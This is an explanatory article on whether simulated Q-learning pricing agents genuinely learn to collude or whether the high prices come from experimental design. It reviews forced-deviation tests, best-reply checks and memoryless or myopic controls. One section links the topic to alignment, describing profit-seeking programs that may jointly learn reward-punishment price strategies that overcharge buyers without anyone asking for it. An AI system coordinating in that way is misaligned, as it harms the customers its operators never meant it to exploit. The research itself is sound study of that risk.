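# How Far Reported Emergent Behaviour in Multi-Agent AI Depends on the Design of the Experiments

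## What the experiments claim and the terms needed to judge them

Multi-agent AI research studies what happens when several learning programs or language models act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Researchers often report emergent behaviour, which is a pattern among the agents that nobody programmed or instructed, such as pricing programs keeping prices high or a population of agents settling on a shared convention. Most of these reports come from experiments, and an experimenter has to make many design choices before the first round, including the learning rule, the length of training, the available actions, the opponents and the wording of a prompt. When a design choice produces a result that the researchers attribute to another cause, the result is an artifact.

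Learned price collusion is the most closely tested of these reports. In the usual experiment, two programs each set the price of one firm's product in a simulated market, aiming only to raise that firm's profit. They exchange no messages and start with no knowledge of the market. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, both charge well above the price that competition would produce. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the best-known simulations and concluded that the programs had learned to collude. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, analysed the same algorithm and saw no reason for alarm. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reviewed the research in *AI and collusion* (2026) and found no overall consensus.

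Two programs that end up with high prices may have learned to collude, or the experiment's set-up may have produced the prices. Which explanation is right depends on what counts as collusion and on how such programs learn.

### The pricing game

Much of the argument concerns one small market, the baseline of Calvano and colleagues, for which den Boer and colleagues give exact figures. Two firms sell similar products, and each unit costs a firm 1 to make. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first firm's share of the buyers is

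$$q_1=\frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{1+e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}},$$

and the second firm's share has the same form. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The factor 4 sets how readily buyers react to a difference in price. A firm's profit is its margin, $p-1$, times its share.

If the firms set prices only once, the competitive price (the Bertrand-Nash price) is 1.473. When both firms charge this price, neither gains by changing its own price alone, and each serves 47 percent of buyers and earns 0.223. The price stays above cost because the products differ a little, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival still keeps some customers.

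The two firms' joint profit peaks at the monopoly price of 1.925. At that price, each firm serves 36 percent of buyers and earns 0.338, about 51 percent more than under competition, and more than a quarter of buyers purchase nothing. Any price above the competitive level of 1.473 is supracompetitive, whatever the reason for it.

In a single round, each firm has an incentive to undercut the monopoly price. If one firm charges 1.925, the other does best by charging about 1.66, which attracts 62 percent of buyers and earns it about 0.412. The first firm's profit falls to about 0.200. The incentive to undercut disappears only when both firms charge 1.473.

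### What makes high prices collusive

Firms in real markets compete repeatedly, so undercutting rivals today can reduce a firm's later profits. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as the use of "strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme". A firm that keeps its price high can expect its rivals to do the same, while a firm that undercuts them can expect retaliation. This scheme produces high prices, but high prices alone do not establish that it exists. Harrington's counterexample is a government price floor, which raises prices above the competitive level without collusion.

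The simplest scheme in Harrington's account uses permanent punishment. Each firm starts at the high price and stays there as long as nobody has ever undercut. After any undercutting, it charges the competitive price for good. Whether this deters a firm depends on the discount factor $\delta$, the weight between 0 and 1 that the firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. (A period is one round of price setting. The experiments leave its length in real time open.)

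In the market above, a firm that keeps to the monopoly price earns 0.338 in every period, a stream worth $0.338/(1-\delta)$ today. A firm that undercuts earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every later period. Keeping the price high pays at least as well when

$$\frac{0.338}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;0.412+\frac{0.223\,\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and collecting the terms in $\delta$ gives

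$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{0.412-0.338}{0.412-0.223}\approx 0.39.$$

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus the 0.115 that the cheater loses in each period of punishment. Calvano and colleagues likewise put the threshold at about 40 percent, and their baseline uses a discount factor of 0.95. At that discount factor, keeping the price high is worth about 6.75 and cheating about 4.65, so a firm that expects permanent retaliation has no reason to cut its price.

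The 0.39 threshold applies to collusion at the monopoly price, enforced by permanent punishment. Firms can sustain collusion at a lower price with a lower discount factor. At a shared price of 1.70, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.17. A discount factor of 0.3 would therefore rule out the monopoly price under this scheme but still allow some collusion.

The threat must also be credible, meaning that carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest. Permanent competition is a credible threat because charging the competitive price is each firm's best reply when the other does the same. Other punishments can also work, such as a short period of very low prices followed by a return to the high level.

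Memoryless and myopic agents cannot collude in this sense. A memoryless agent cannot react to past prices, so it cannot punish. A myopic agent values only the current period's profit ($\delta=0$), so the threat of later punishment cannot deter it. If agents of either kind settle on high prices, the cause is something other than collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion spurious when programs keep their prices high only because they haven't learned that undercutting would earn them more. Retaliation plays no part. In genuine collusion, an agent that undercuts ends up worse off. The two can look identical on a price chart. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, complain that machine-learning papers often ignore this distinction and apply the word "collusion" to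 any price above the competitive benchmark.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can also arise when neither firm's algorithm contains an explicit threat and neither firm is making a mistake. In its model, one firm uses a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule whose long-run average profit roughly matches or beats what the best single fixed price would have earned. The other firm ignores its rival and draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution. Both firms then earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue. For a stricter class of no-regret algorithms, there is a price distribution that leaves neither firm able to gain by switching algorithms.

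Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replied that this outcome is non-competitive but is not collusion, because the learning firm is only doing its best against the prices it faces, while collusion requires the choices of both firms. Hartline is right under Harrington's definition, since neither firm punishes the other. The outcome is not spurious collusion either, since neither firm has failed to learn. A researcher who finds high prices without punishment therefore still has to show that the agents could have done better before attributing the prices to a failure of learning.

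The legal test for collusion differs from the economic one. American and European competition law prohibits agreements to limit competition, and Harrington observes that successful cases have almost always included evidence of overt communication. Two programs that punish each other's price cuts without communicating would be colluding in the economic sense but, on Harrington's reading, would not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute against cartels. This gap is one reason economists took up the simulations.

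### How the programs learn

Most of the pricing experiments use Q-learning, a learning rule that keeps a table of estimated long-run values, one for each action in each state. In the baseline market, an action is a choice from a list of 15 prices, called the price grid, and a state is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. The table therefore has 3,375 entries, 15 for each of the 225 states. The program has no model of demand and represents nothing about the rival except the rival's last price.

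Each period the program picks a price, observes its profit $\pi_t$ and the new state $s'$, and revises the single entry it has just used:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi_t+\delta\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The bracketed term is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

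Some invented numbers show how a punishment could get into such a table. Take $\alpha=0.15$ and $\delta=0.95$, and suppose the entry for undercutting a high-priced rival stands at 5.00. The program undercuts and earns 0.412. If the rival tends to answer with low prices, the best entry in the new state might be 4.50, and the revised entry is

$$0.85\times 5.00+0.15\times(0.412+0.95\times 4.50)\approx 4.95.$$

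The cut earned a high immediate reward, but its estimated value still fell. If the rival had not reacted, the best entry in the new state might have been 6.50, and the same cut would have raised the estimate to about 5.24. After enough cuts that the rival reacts to, the program learns to keep its price high, although its code contains no rule about punishment.

For the table to become accurate, the program must try prices that currently look inferior. This is exploration. In the method that Calvano and colleagues used, the program picks a price uniformly at random with probability

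$$\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$$

and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry in its current state. Exploration starts at 100 percent and fades. With $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, the value they study most closely, the program still chooses at random in about two thirds of periods after 100,000 rounds, and in about 2 percent after a million.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that a program cannot learn collusion while its rival prices at random, because a random rival does not punish price cuts. The program can learn about retaliation only after the rival has mostly stopped exploring. By then the program is exploring little itself, so it seldom tests a price cut. The exploration schedule, which the experimenter chooses, thus affects both whether an agent finds out that undercutting pays and whether it finds out that undercutting brings retaliation.

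Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that, for a single learner in a fixed environment, the table converges to the true values with probability 1 under a few conditions. Rewards must be bounded, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The proof also assumes that the average reward and the probability of moving to each next state depend only on the current state and action.

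A second learner breaks that assumption. When the rival revises its table, the same price in the same state starts to earn a different profit and lead to a different next state, so the values the first program is estimating change as it learns. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes the other agents' changing policies as part of each agent's effective environment, which is why the single-agent guarantees no longer hold. The pricing experiments also depart from the theorem's other conditions. They keep the learning rate constant, and exploration fades so quickly that, at the settings above, random choice would visit each entry only about 20 times on average, however long the run.

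Two learners can still succeed. Calvano and colleagues accept that neither a stable outcome nor a good one is guaranteed in advance, and they check for both after training. A researcher cannot assume that a trained program is doing the best it can against its rival, and needs evidence of this from each run.

To put outcomes on a common scale, Calvano and colleagues calculate how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. They call this measure the profit gain:

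$$\text{profit gain}=\frac{\text{average profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}.$$

All three profits are per firm, and the average covers the periods after training. Competition scores 0 and monopoly 1. If the two firms average 0.320 each, the profit gain is $(0.320-0.223)/(0.338-0.223)$, or about 0.85.

In this market, a score of 0.85 means that profits rose by about 44 percent, not 85 percent. Small positive scores are little evidence of collusion, because the competitive price is not on the 15-price grid and two firms that both charge the nearest grid price above it already score about 0.12. The larger limitation is that the profit gain measures only an outcome, so genuine and spurious collusion can produce the same score.

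### Three complaints that share the name "artifact"

Critics who call learned collusion an artifact may be making any of three claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

Apparent collusion may be spurious if the agents simply failed to optimise. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, whose Q-learning firms chose output instead of price. Those firms held output below the competitive level, which raises prices, and held it lower still when they were myopic and had no memory. Punishment cannot explain that result, because firms without memory cannot respond to a rival's earlier choices. The direct check is to freeze one trained program's strategy, compute the best possible reply to it, and measure how much more profit that reply would earn than the other program's strategy.

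Agents can fall short of a best reply by a little or a lot. Frick applied a more modern learning algorithm to the same kind of market and found that learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations. Where punishment did not support the high prices, a profitable cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Strictly speaking, those agents were not playing their best reply, but it would be a stretch to say they had missed an obvious opportunity.

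Economists also disagree about how much a failure to optimise matters in practice. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard badly optimising algorithms quickly, which would leave regulators little to worry about. Harrington introduces the problem with a story that makes this less certain. Two managers each install pricing software that they do not understand, see profits settle above the old level, and keep it. Even if the software is missing a still better price, neither manager has reason to complain, and they would have to try undercutting to find out. Customers pay too much whether or not the software has found the most profitable price.

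Another objection is that the result holds only in narrow settings. The agents may punish price cuts as the definition requires, but only under one learning rule, one way of exploring or one kind of opponent. In the 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues stress that both competitors use the same algorithm, parameters and possible prices, and start at the same moment. They argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange such a match. They also report that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning, which makes it harder to see why both firms would keep using Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues had varied the learning rate and the speed of exploration across 10,000 combinations, which answers the objection that the parameters were hand-picked but does not explain why rivals would choose matching software.

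Finally, a result may be genuine in the simulation but fail to carry over to the real world. The most obvious obstacle is time. Q-learning can need about a million periods, which is more than a century if each period lasts an hour. Frick's faster learners need about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years. Harrington treated it as an open question how far collusion would arise in settings as rich as actual markets. Repeating the simulation more carefully cannot answer that question, because the doubt is about what the simulation leaves out.

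### Why the difference matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Learned collusion is relevant to alignment because each firm gives its program only the goal of making a profit, and the programs may together learn a strategy that harms buyers and that nobody requested. The CMA considers it possible that advanced systems with a profit objective will learn to coordinate without any human intending to collude. Researchers have also tested similar pricing games with language-model agents, which choose actions after reading a text description of their situation.

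Genuine and spurious collusion lead to opposite forecasts about more capable systems. If programs keep prices high because they have learned that a cut brings retaliation, stronger learners should find such strategies sooner, as Frick's results suggest. If they do so because they never discovered the gain from undercutting, stronger learners should discover it, and prices should fall. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that fits this second forecast, in which programs that also calculated what other prices would have earned moved to competitive prices. The remedies also differ, because more exploration may cure a failure to learn but may also give patient agents the experience they need to learn punishment.

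The other two complaints concern how widely a sound result applies. One set of conditions is enough to show that agents can learn to collude without instruction, provided that the agents actually punish price cuts. To support the claim that learning agents tend to collude, the result must hold across different algorithms, rivals and markets. A warning about systems already in use needs evidence from the conditions in which firms run them.

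## The simulations that reported learned collusion

The debate began with *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008), which simulated firms that choose their output. It reported that Q-learning firms "generally learn to collude with each other", although they usually did not reach the monopoly outcome. The study varied the number of firms, the learning rate, the discount factor and the length of memory. According to Pai and colleagues, average profits stayed above the competitive level in every setting.

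Waltman and Kaymak saw the result for firms without memory as a strength of the model, since few other learning models could explain collusive behaviour without a punishment mechanism or communication. In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues instead call it spurious collusion and suspect that the exploration schedule caused it. The firms chose at random at first, then increasingly favoured the actions with the highest estimated values. Exploration seems to have faded so fast that the firms never learned the value of their other options.

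The 2020 simulations by the same group addressed this weakness by examining the strategies behind the prices as well as the prices themselves.

### The design of the 2020 simulations

Calvano and colleagues placed two identical Q-learning programs in the baseline market described above. The programs chose from 15 evenly spaced prices, about 0.039 apart, from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). Each program's table started with the values its prices would have against a rival that always chose at random.

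The researchers chose Q-learning partly because it has few parameters, which leaves an experimenter little room to tune the result. The two most important are the learning rate $\alpha$ and the rate $\beta$ at which exploration fades. They tested 100 values of $\alpha$ between 0.025 and 0.25 and 100 values of $\beta$ up to 0.00002, running 1,000 sessions at each of the 10,000 combinations. When exploration fades fastest, the algorithm visits each table entry by random choice only about four times on average, which they considered barely enough for decent learning. When it fades slowest, the average is about 450 visits.

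A session ended once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 consecutive periods. The researchers capped sessions at a billion periods, but nearly all settled long before that, typically after between 400,000 and several million.

The paper attributes these long runs to exploration, and one of its figures there is wrong. It puts the chance of a random choice after 100,000 periods, at $\beta=0.00001$, at 14 percent. The paper's own formula gives

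$$e^{-\beta t}=e^{-0.00001\times 100{,}000}=e^{-1}\approx 0.37,$$

or 37 percent. The printed figure matches $\beta=0.00002$, the fastest fade on the grid. The error has no bearing on the simulations, and the correct figure supports the explanation better, because a rival that still chooses at random more than a third of the time is even harder to learn about.

A weakness of the stopping rule is that a strategy can stop changing because the program rarely tries anything else. With $\beta=0.00001$ and $\alpha=0.125$, sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average, and in the last 100,000 periods of a session that long, each program makes only about 35 random choices. The researchers therefore needed a separate check on whether the programs had learned well.

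### Profits and best replies

Across the whole grid, the average profit gain lay between 70 and 90 percent. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. The gain tended to be largest when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both low, which made the programs forget slowly and explore a lot, but it fell again if either parameter was too low.

For closer study, the researchers picked $\alpha=0.15$ and $\beta=0.000004$. The 1,000 sessions at this setting ended in several different ways:

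| Long-run prices | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Share in equilibrium on the path of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, same for both firms | 27.7% | 0.866 | 68.6% |
| Constant, different for each firm | 36.6% | 0.855 | 66.1% |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 0.846 | 29.4% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 0.793 | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 0.849 | 50.5% |

The last column reports the results of the best-reply check described earlier, which the researchers applied to each program in turn. A session is in equilibrium on the path of play if both programs choose best replies in the states they reach. About half the sessions met this condition.

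The sessions that failed fell only slightly short. On average, programs at this setting gave up 0.2 percent of the profit they could have earned, and the average loss did not exceed 1.2 percent at any setting on the grid. Many of the misses occurred because the ideal reply lay between two available prices and the program settled on the wrong one.

The equilibrium sessions are the strongest evidence in the paper. At a profit gain near 0.85, a firm could raise its current-period profit by undercutting, so keeping the price high can be a best reply only if the rival punishes cuts. The average profit gain was 0.854 in these sessions, which implies about 0.844 in the others, so the high prices did not depend on programs missing better options.

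Punishment happens off the path of play, in states that arise only after someone has departed from the usual prices, and the programs did less well in those states. Economists consider a threat fully credible only if the players' strategies are best replies to each other in every state. Calvano and colleagues report that the two programs very rarely met this standard in all 225 states. The average loss over all states was 1.8 percent.

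The learned threats usually fail that strict standard, because a program facing an unusual pair of prices could often do slightly better by departing from its strategy. This does not weaken deterrence as long as the strategies stay fixed, since the rival will carry out the punishment anyway. The failure could matter if the programs kept exploring and found the better response.

### The forced-deviation test

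Calvano and colleagues also observed the punishments directly. After a session had settled, they made one program cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. The rival followed its learned strategy throughout, and the program that had cut its price returned to its own learned strategy from the next period.

On average across the 1,000 sessions, the rival also cut its price, and both prices then returned to their earlier levels. Most of these price wars ended within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less discounted profit than it would have by keeping its price high.

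Sessions that settled at a shared price of 1.78 show how retaliation makes a price cut unprofitable. Suppose one firm drops to 1.58. By the demand formula given earlier, its profit for that period rises from about 0.323 to 0.355. In the next period, the rival lowers its price by 13 percent on average, to about 1.54, and the first firm charges about 1.55. At those prices, the first firm earns about 0.25. One period of retaliation costs it more than twice what it gained from the cut, and prices still take several periods to recover. Over the whole episode, the cut reduced the firm's discounted profit by 3 percent on average.

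The size of the first firm's price cut made almost no difference to the rival's response. Whether the first firm dropped from 1.78 to 1.43 or only to 1.74, the rival's next price was about 13 percent below the old level. The first firm also moved to about 1.55, raising its price after a deep cut and lowering it further after a shallow one.

The researchers emphasised the shallow price cuts, after which both prices fell below the level of the original cut before recovering. If the two programs had just been drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance, prices should have started rising at once. The further fall is easier to explain as punishment. Punishments also tended to be harsher at the grid settings where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76.

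The simplest theory of collusion relies on permanent punishments, but these never appeared in the simulations. Calvano and colleagues give a plausible reason. While the programs are still exploring, one of them will sooner or later cut its price by accident, and a permanent punishment would then keep both at low prices until further exploration freed them. Strategies that restore the high price can survive such accidents. In 92 percent of sessions, the two programs eventually returned to their long-run prices from all 225 possible starting states.

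Few later studies test for punishment this thoroughly. Pai and colleagues find that three of the nine peer-reviewed studies they list of learning agents that set prices or quantities for firms, including Waltman and Kaymak's, included no forced-deviation test. They argue that researchers should show that deviations are unprofitable before claiming collusion.

### Punishment of price rises

A firm that raises its price increases its rival's profit. In the example above, if one firm raises its price from 1.78 to 1.85 while the other keeps its price the same, the first firm's profit falls from 0.323 to 0.296 and its rival's rises to 0.359. Colluding managers might take such a move as an invitation to charge more.

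*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that the programs respond to price rises with aggressive price wars too. It also found that programs may settle on outcomes worse for the firms than ordinary competition, and then punish departures from them. Pai and colleagues think that punishing price rises is inconsistent with any rational collusive strategy and more suggestive of unstable learning.

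That conclusion is too strong. As Calvano and colleagues replied in their 2023 note, firms following textbook strategies punish price rises as well as cuts. Under the usual permanent-punishment strategy, a firm returns to the competitive price after any departure from the agreed price, whether up or down. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour they found is possible in equilibrium. Outcomes worse than competition are possible in equilibrium too, because when firms are patient enough and can observe one another, the threat of punishment can sustain many different price levels.

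Calvano and colleagues call the behaviour "puzzling" because the programs learn only by trial and error, and it is not obvious what experience would teach them to punish a price rise. The learned strategies partly explain it. According to the 2020 paper, the programs settle on one pair of prices, or a cycle of prices, and respond to any move away from it with lower prices. Once both programs' tables prescribe low prices after such a move, neither gains much by being the only one to charge a high price, whether the earlier move was a rise or a cut.

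The main result of the forced-deviation test therefore still holds, because undercutting still loses money. However, the programs learned to respond with a price war to almost any departure from one pair of prices they treated as normal, rather than to punish cheats specifically. The normal pair need not be profitable.

### Whether the price pattern proves collusion

Den Boer and colleagues made a more basic objection in the 2022 version of their paper. They argued, with a counterexample, that a price war followed by a recovery does not show that the underlying strategies are collusive.

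The example reduces the market to two prices, the competitive 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. Both firms charge the high price in every period except the one immediately after firm 1 has undercut firm 2, when both charge the low price. Forcing firm 1 to cut its price once then produces this sequence:

| Period | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 |
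| Forced cut | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.368 |
| Next period | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 |
| Afterwards | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 |

If firm 1 cuts its price, it gains 0.030 in one period and loses 0.115 in the next, so the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.27. The two strategies do not form an equilibrium, although the pattern looks just like retaliation and forgiveness. Firm 1 never reacts when firm 2 undercuts, so firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338.

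The example shows that a price pattern alone cannot prove collusion, even in a single session. It weakens the 2020 results as a whole less, because both of the paper's other measurements would tend to expose strategies like these. A forced price cut by firm 2 would have been profitable. The two programs are identical before training, so the one the researchers forced to cut its price should have been in firm 2's position about half the time. Fewer than 5 percent of forced cuts were profitable, so such lopsided pairs should make up less than a tenth of sessions. The best-reply check would also show that firm 2 gives up about 8 percent of its attainable profit, far more than the 0.2 percent average in the simulations.

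Den Boer and colleagues also object to the heavy use of averages. An average price path can show a cut and a recovery even if a substantial minority of sessions follow a different path. They ask for a formal definition of a punishment scheme and a count of the sessions that meet it. The 95 percent figure partly addresses this because it counts individual cuts, but it measures only how often a cut lost money, not how often the rival lowered its price in response. They would also like tests with permanent price increases and decreases.

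In their own simulations of the two-price market, each firm has only 16 possible strategies, so a computer can check every pair. At a discount factor of 0.95, three kinds of equilibrium exist once exploration has faded far enough. In one, both firms always charge the competitive price. The other two involve punishment. In the first of these, the punishment is permanent. In the second, called win-stay-lose-shift, a firm charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the previous period and the low price otherwise.

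Of 1,000 runs, about 41 percent ended in win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4 percent in permanent punishment and 3.6 percent in permanent competition. The remaining 53 percent or so ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a considerable share of the high prices must have come from strategies that were not collusive equilibria.

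Den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning programs do not "systematically" learn to collude. Calvano and colleagues had used that word, and Den Boer and colleagues take it to mean that the programs end up colluding with probability one, a standard few learning experiments could meet. On a looser reading, reaching collusive equilibria in more than two runs out of five is a substantial result for programs that nobody told to cooperate. The share rose to about 55 percent when exploration faded more slowly. These figures also come from a market with two prices, and the 15-price market has too many strategy pairs to list, since their number has 530 digits.

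The researchers also describe the collusive outcomes as "pre-programmed, as it were", because the experimenter decides that the programs can remember past prices, that exploration fades, and that both firms use the same algorithm. Those choices determine whether a collusive equilibrium exists, but they do not force the programs to find it. Permanent competition is also an equilibrium of the two-price market, under every discount factor and level of exploration the researchers considered, and the programs reached it much less often than they reached collusion.

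### Klein's turn-taking market

In the simulations above, both firms change their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considered this unrealistic for pricing software and had two Q-learning programs take turns instead. Each program keeps its price for two periods, then chooses its next price based only on its rival's current one. With seven possible prices, this requires a table of only 49 entries, compared with 3,375 in the market Calvano and colleagues studied.

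The products cost nothing to make and are identical, so a firm with the higher price sells nothing. Klein measured profits against a demanding competitive benchmark, a cycle in which the firms undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. With seven prices, this cycle earns each firm about 0.061 per period, while the monopoly price earns it 0.125. Klein counted a run as collusive only if profits exceeded the benchmark and each program played a best reply to the other.

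The programs often met this standard when they had few prices to choose from, but finer price grids increasingly led to price cycles. Klein also forced one firm to deviate, and found that the programs sustained collusion through reward and punishment. The result shows that programs can learn to punish deviations even when firms do not set prices simultaneously.

Turn-taking is also a design choice, and it may favour collusion. Calvano and colleagues doubt the assumption that a firm is committed to its price for two periods, because real software can change prices very quickly. They cite theory and laboratory experiments suggesting that such commitment makes coordination easier. Both studies report learned punishment, but neither shows which timing better represents a market.

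### Limits that the authors stated

Calvano and colleagues thought their findings "should probably ring an alarm bell" for competition policy, but they called the work a proof of concept and its conclusions tentative. They let the programs explore and interact until their behaviour settled, however long that took, and left the speed of learning as an open problem. They also tested many changes to the market, including more firms and random demand, but only one at a time.

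None of those variations included lasting changes in a single firm's costs or demand. In a real market, a firm may lower its price because its costs have fallen, and a rival that sees only the price cannot tell this from an attempt to steal customers. The rival will start price wars over innocent changes if it punishes every cut, but undercutting may become profitable if it lets cuts pass. The researchers acknowledged that this could make collusion harder to sustain.

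They also recognised that two programs of the same type may coordinate more easily than two different ones, and called for tests with mixed algorithms. Klein added that although firms do use pricing software that learns, few are likely to rely on Q-learning alone, because of its practical limitations.

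## Control experiments in which collusion is impossible

The forced price cuts showed that the trained programs retaliate, but not that retaliation keeps prices high, since the programs might have reached high prices without it. A negative control, a version of the experiment in which the claimed cause cannot operate, can help test this. Memoryless and myopic agents can serve as controls because neither can collude and competitive pricing is their only equilibrium. If their prices stay high, punishment cannot be the cause.

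These controls are less clean than they look, because each also changes how well the agents learn. Removing memory shrinks the table in the baseline market from 3,375 entries to 15, so the same number of random choices tests each entry 225 times as often. Prices might then fall because the agents learned better, and not because they lost the ability to punish. Making the agents myopic leaves the table's size alone but speeds up forgetting. When a program keeps choosing the same price in the same state, the Q-learning rule reduces to

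$$Q_{t+1}=[1-\alpha(1-\delta)]\,Q_t+\alpha\pi.$$

With a learning rate of 0.15, the old estimate keeps 99.25 percent of its weight each period when the discount factor is 0.95, but only 85 percent when it is 0. High prices in a control are strong evidence that agents can reach them without punishment. Low prices are weaker evidence that punishment kept prices high in the main experiment, because the faster decay of old estimates could also have lowered them.

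### The controls in the 2020 simulations

Calvano and colleagues ran both controls in their 2020 paper. As they lowered the discount factor, the average profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35. Rounding to the price grid can account for about 12 of those 16 points. Below 0.35 the gain rose again slightly, although theory predicts no collusion when future profits carry no weight. The researchers attribute this rise to faster forgetting, which can impede learning while both programs are exploring heavily.

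Memoryless programs earned "modest profit gains", only slightly more than rounding would produce. This suggests that removing memory eliminates most of the 85 percent gain in the main experiment. The researchers concluded that their programs learn to compete, at least approximately, when competition is the only equilibrium, and that the high prices elsewhere must come from more sophisticated strategies. Waltman and Kaymak's earlier results with myopic, memoryless firms had suggested the opposite.

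### Two ways of updating

The best-known evidence against the punishment account comes from two papers by the same economists. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) built a market in which both controls apply. Two firms sell identical products that cost 2 to make. Buyers want one unit in total, take it from the cheaper firm, and pay up to 10, which is therefore the monopoly price. If both firms charge the same price, they split the sale. Each firm's program chooses from 100 prices between 0.01 and 10, and the competitive prices on this grid are 2.03 and 2.13.

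A program that has no memory and gives no weight to future profits needs only a list of 100 values, one for each price. In each period it picks the price with the highest value, observes its profit and revises the list. The experiment compares two ways of revising the list.

Under asynchronous updating, the program revises only the value of the price it has just charged. If it charged $p_k$ and its rival charged $r_k$, the new value is

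$$W_{k+1}(p_k)=(1-\alpha)\,W_k(p_k)+\alpha\,\pi(p_k,r_k),$$

and the other 99 values stay as they were. The program needs to know nothing except its own profit. This is the kind of updating that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020.

Under synchronous updating, the program also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and revises the whole list:

$$W_{k+1}(p)=(1-\alpha)\,W_k(p)+\alpha\,\pi(p,r_k)\quad\text{for every }p.$$

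For this it must see the rival's price and know both demand and its own cost.

In 100 runs with a learning rate of 0.1, asynchronous programs settled at a median price of 8.34, and no run ended below 5.06. Synchronous programs reached a price of 2.13 in every run, after about 105 periods.

Suppose both firms charge 8.89, the price at which one of the asynchronous runs ended. Each earns half the margin, or about 3.45. A firm that moved one step down the grid to 8.79 would take the whole sale and earn 6.79. Suppose also that its program currently values 8.79 at 3.00. An asynchronous program updates only the value of the price it charges, so 8.79 stays at 3.00, below 3.45, and the program never makes the move. A synchronous program also calculates the 6.79 it would have earned, and raises the value of 8.79 to 3.38 after one period and 3.72 after two. Because 3.72 is more than 3.45, it then undercuts.

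The value of 8.79 could be so low because the researchers drew each starting value at random between 10 and 20, although no price can earn more than 8. When a program tries a price, it therefore earns less than expected, lowers that price's value, and moves on to another. Computer scientists call this way of exploring optimistic initialization. A price that starts at 15 and loses the sale every time drops below 3.45 after 14 tries, whatever it might earn against a rival that charges more. Prices settle when both programs happen to charge the same price and half the sale at that price is worth more than the value of any other price on their lists. In the run that ended at 8.89, this took 1,645 periods, and the firms had matched prices 22 times before it happened.

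*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, the longer paper by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), proves that the contrast does not depend on this demand curve. If myopic synchronous programs settle on constant prices, those prices must be competitive. Asynchronous programs can settle on any price on the grid if their starting values vary enough. The chance of a high price still depends on the market. With three firms, 71.5 percent of asynchronous runs ended above the competitive level, compared with 0.1 percent with ten firms.

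Full synchronous updating requires a pricing program to have a lot of information, so the researchers also tried a version that uses only the fact that demand does not rise with price. If the program sold half a unit at 6, it would have sold no more than that at 7, so it lowers its estimated value for 7 if that estimate is too high to be consistent with this limit. This small addition brought the median price down to 2.13 and the highest price in any run down to 3.84. Asker and colleagues think real pricing software would use at least this much information, since even a shopkeeper makes such inferences.

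They then restored memory and patience one at a time, on a coarser grid of 25 prices. The median asynchronous price was 8.34 with neither, 8.75 with memory alone, and 10 with both memory and patience (a discount factor of 0.95). The highest competitive price on that grid is about 2.51, so roughly three quarters of the rise from there to the monopoly price occurred among agents that could not collude.

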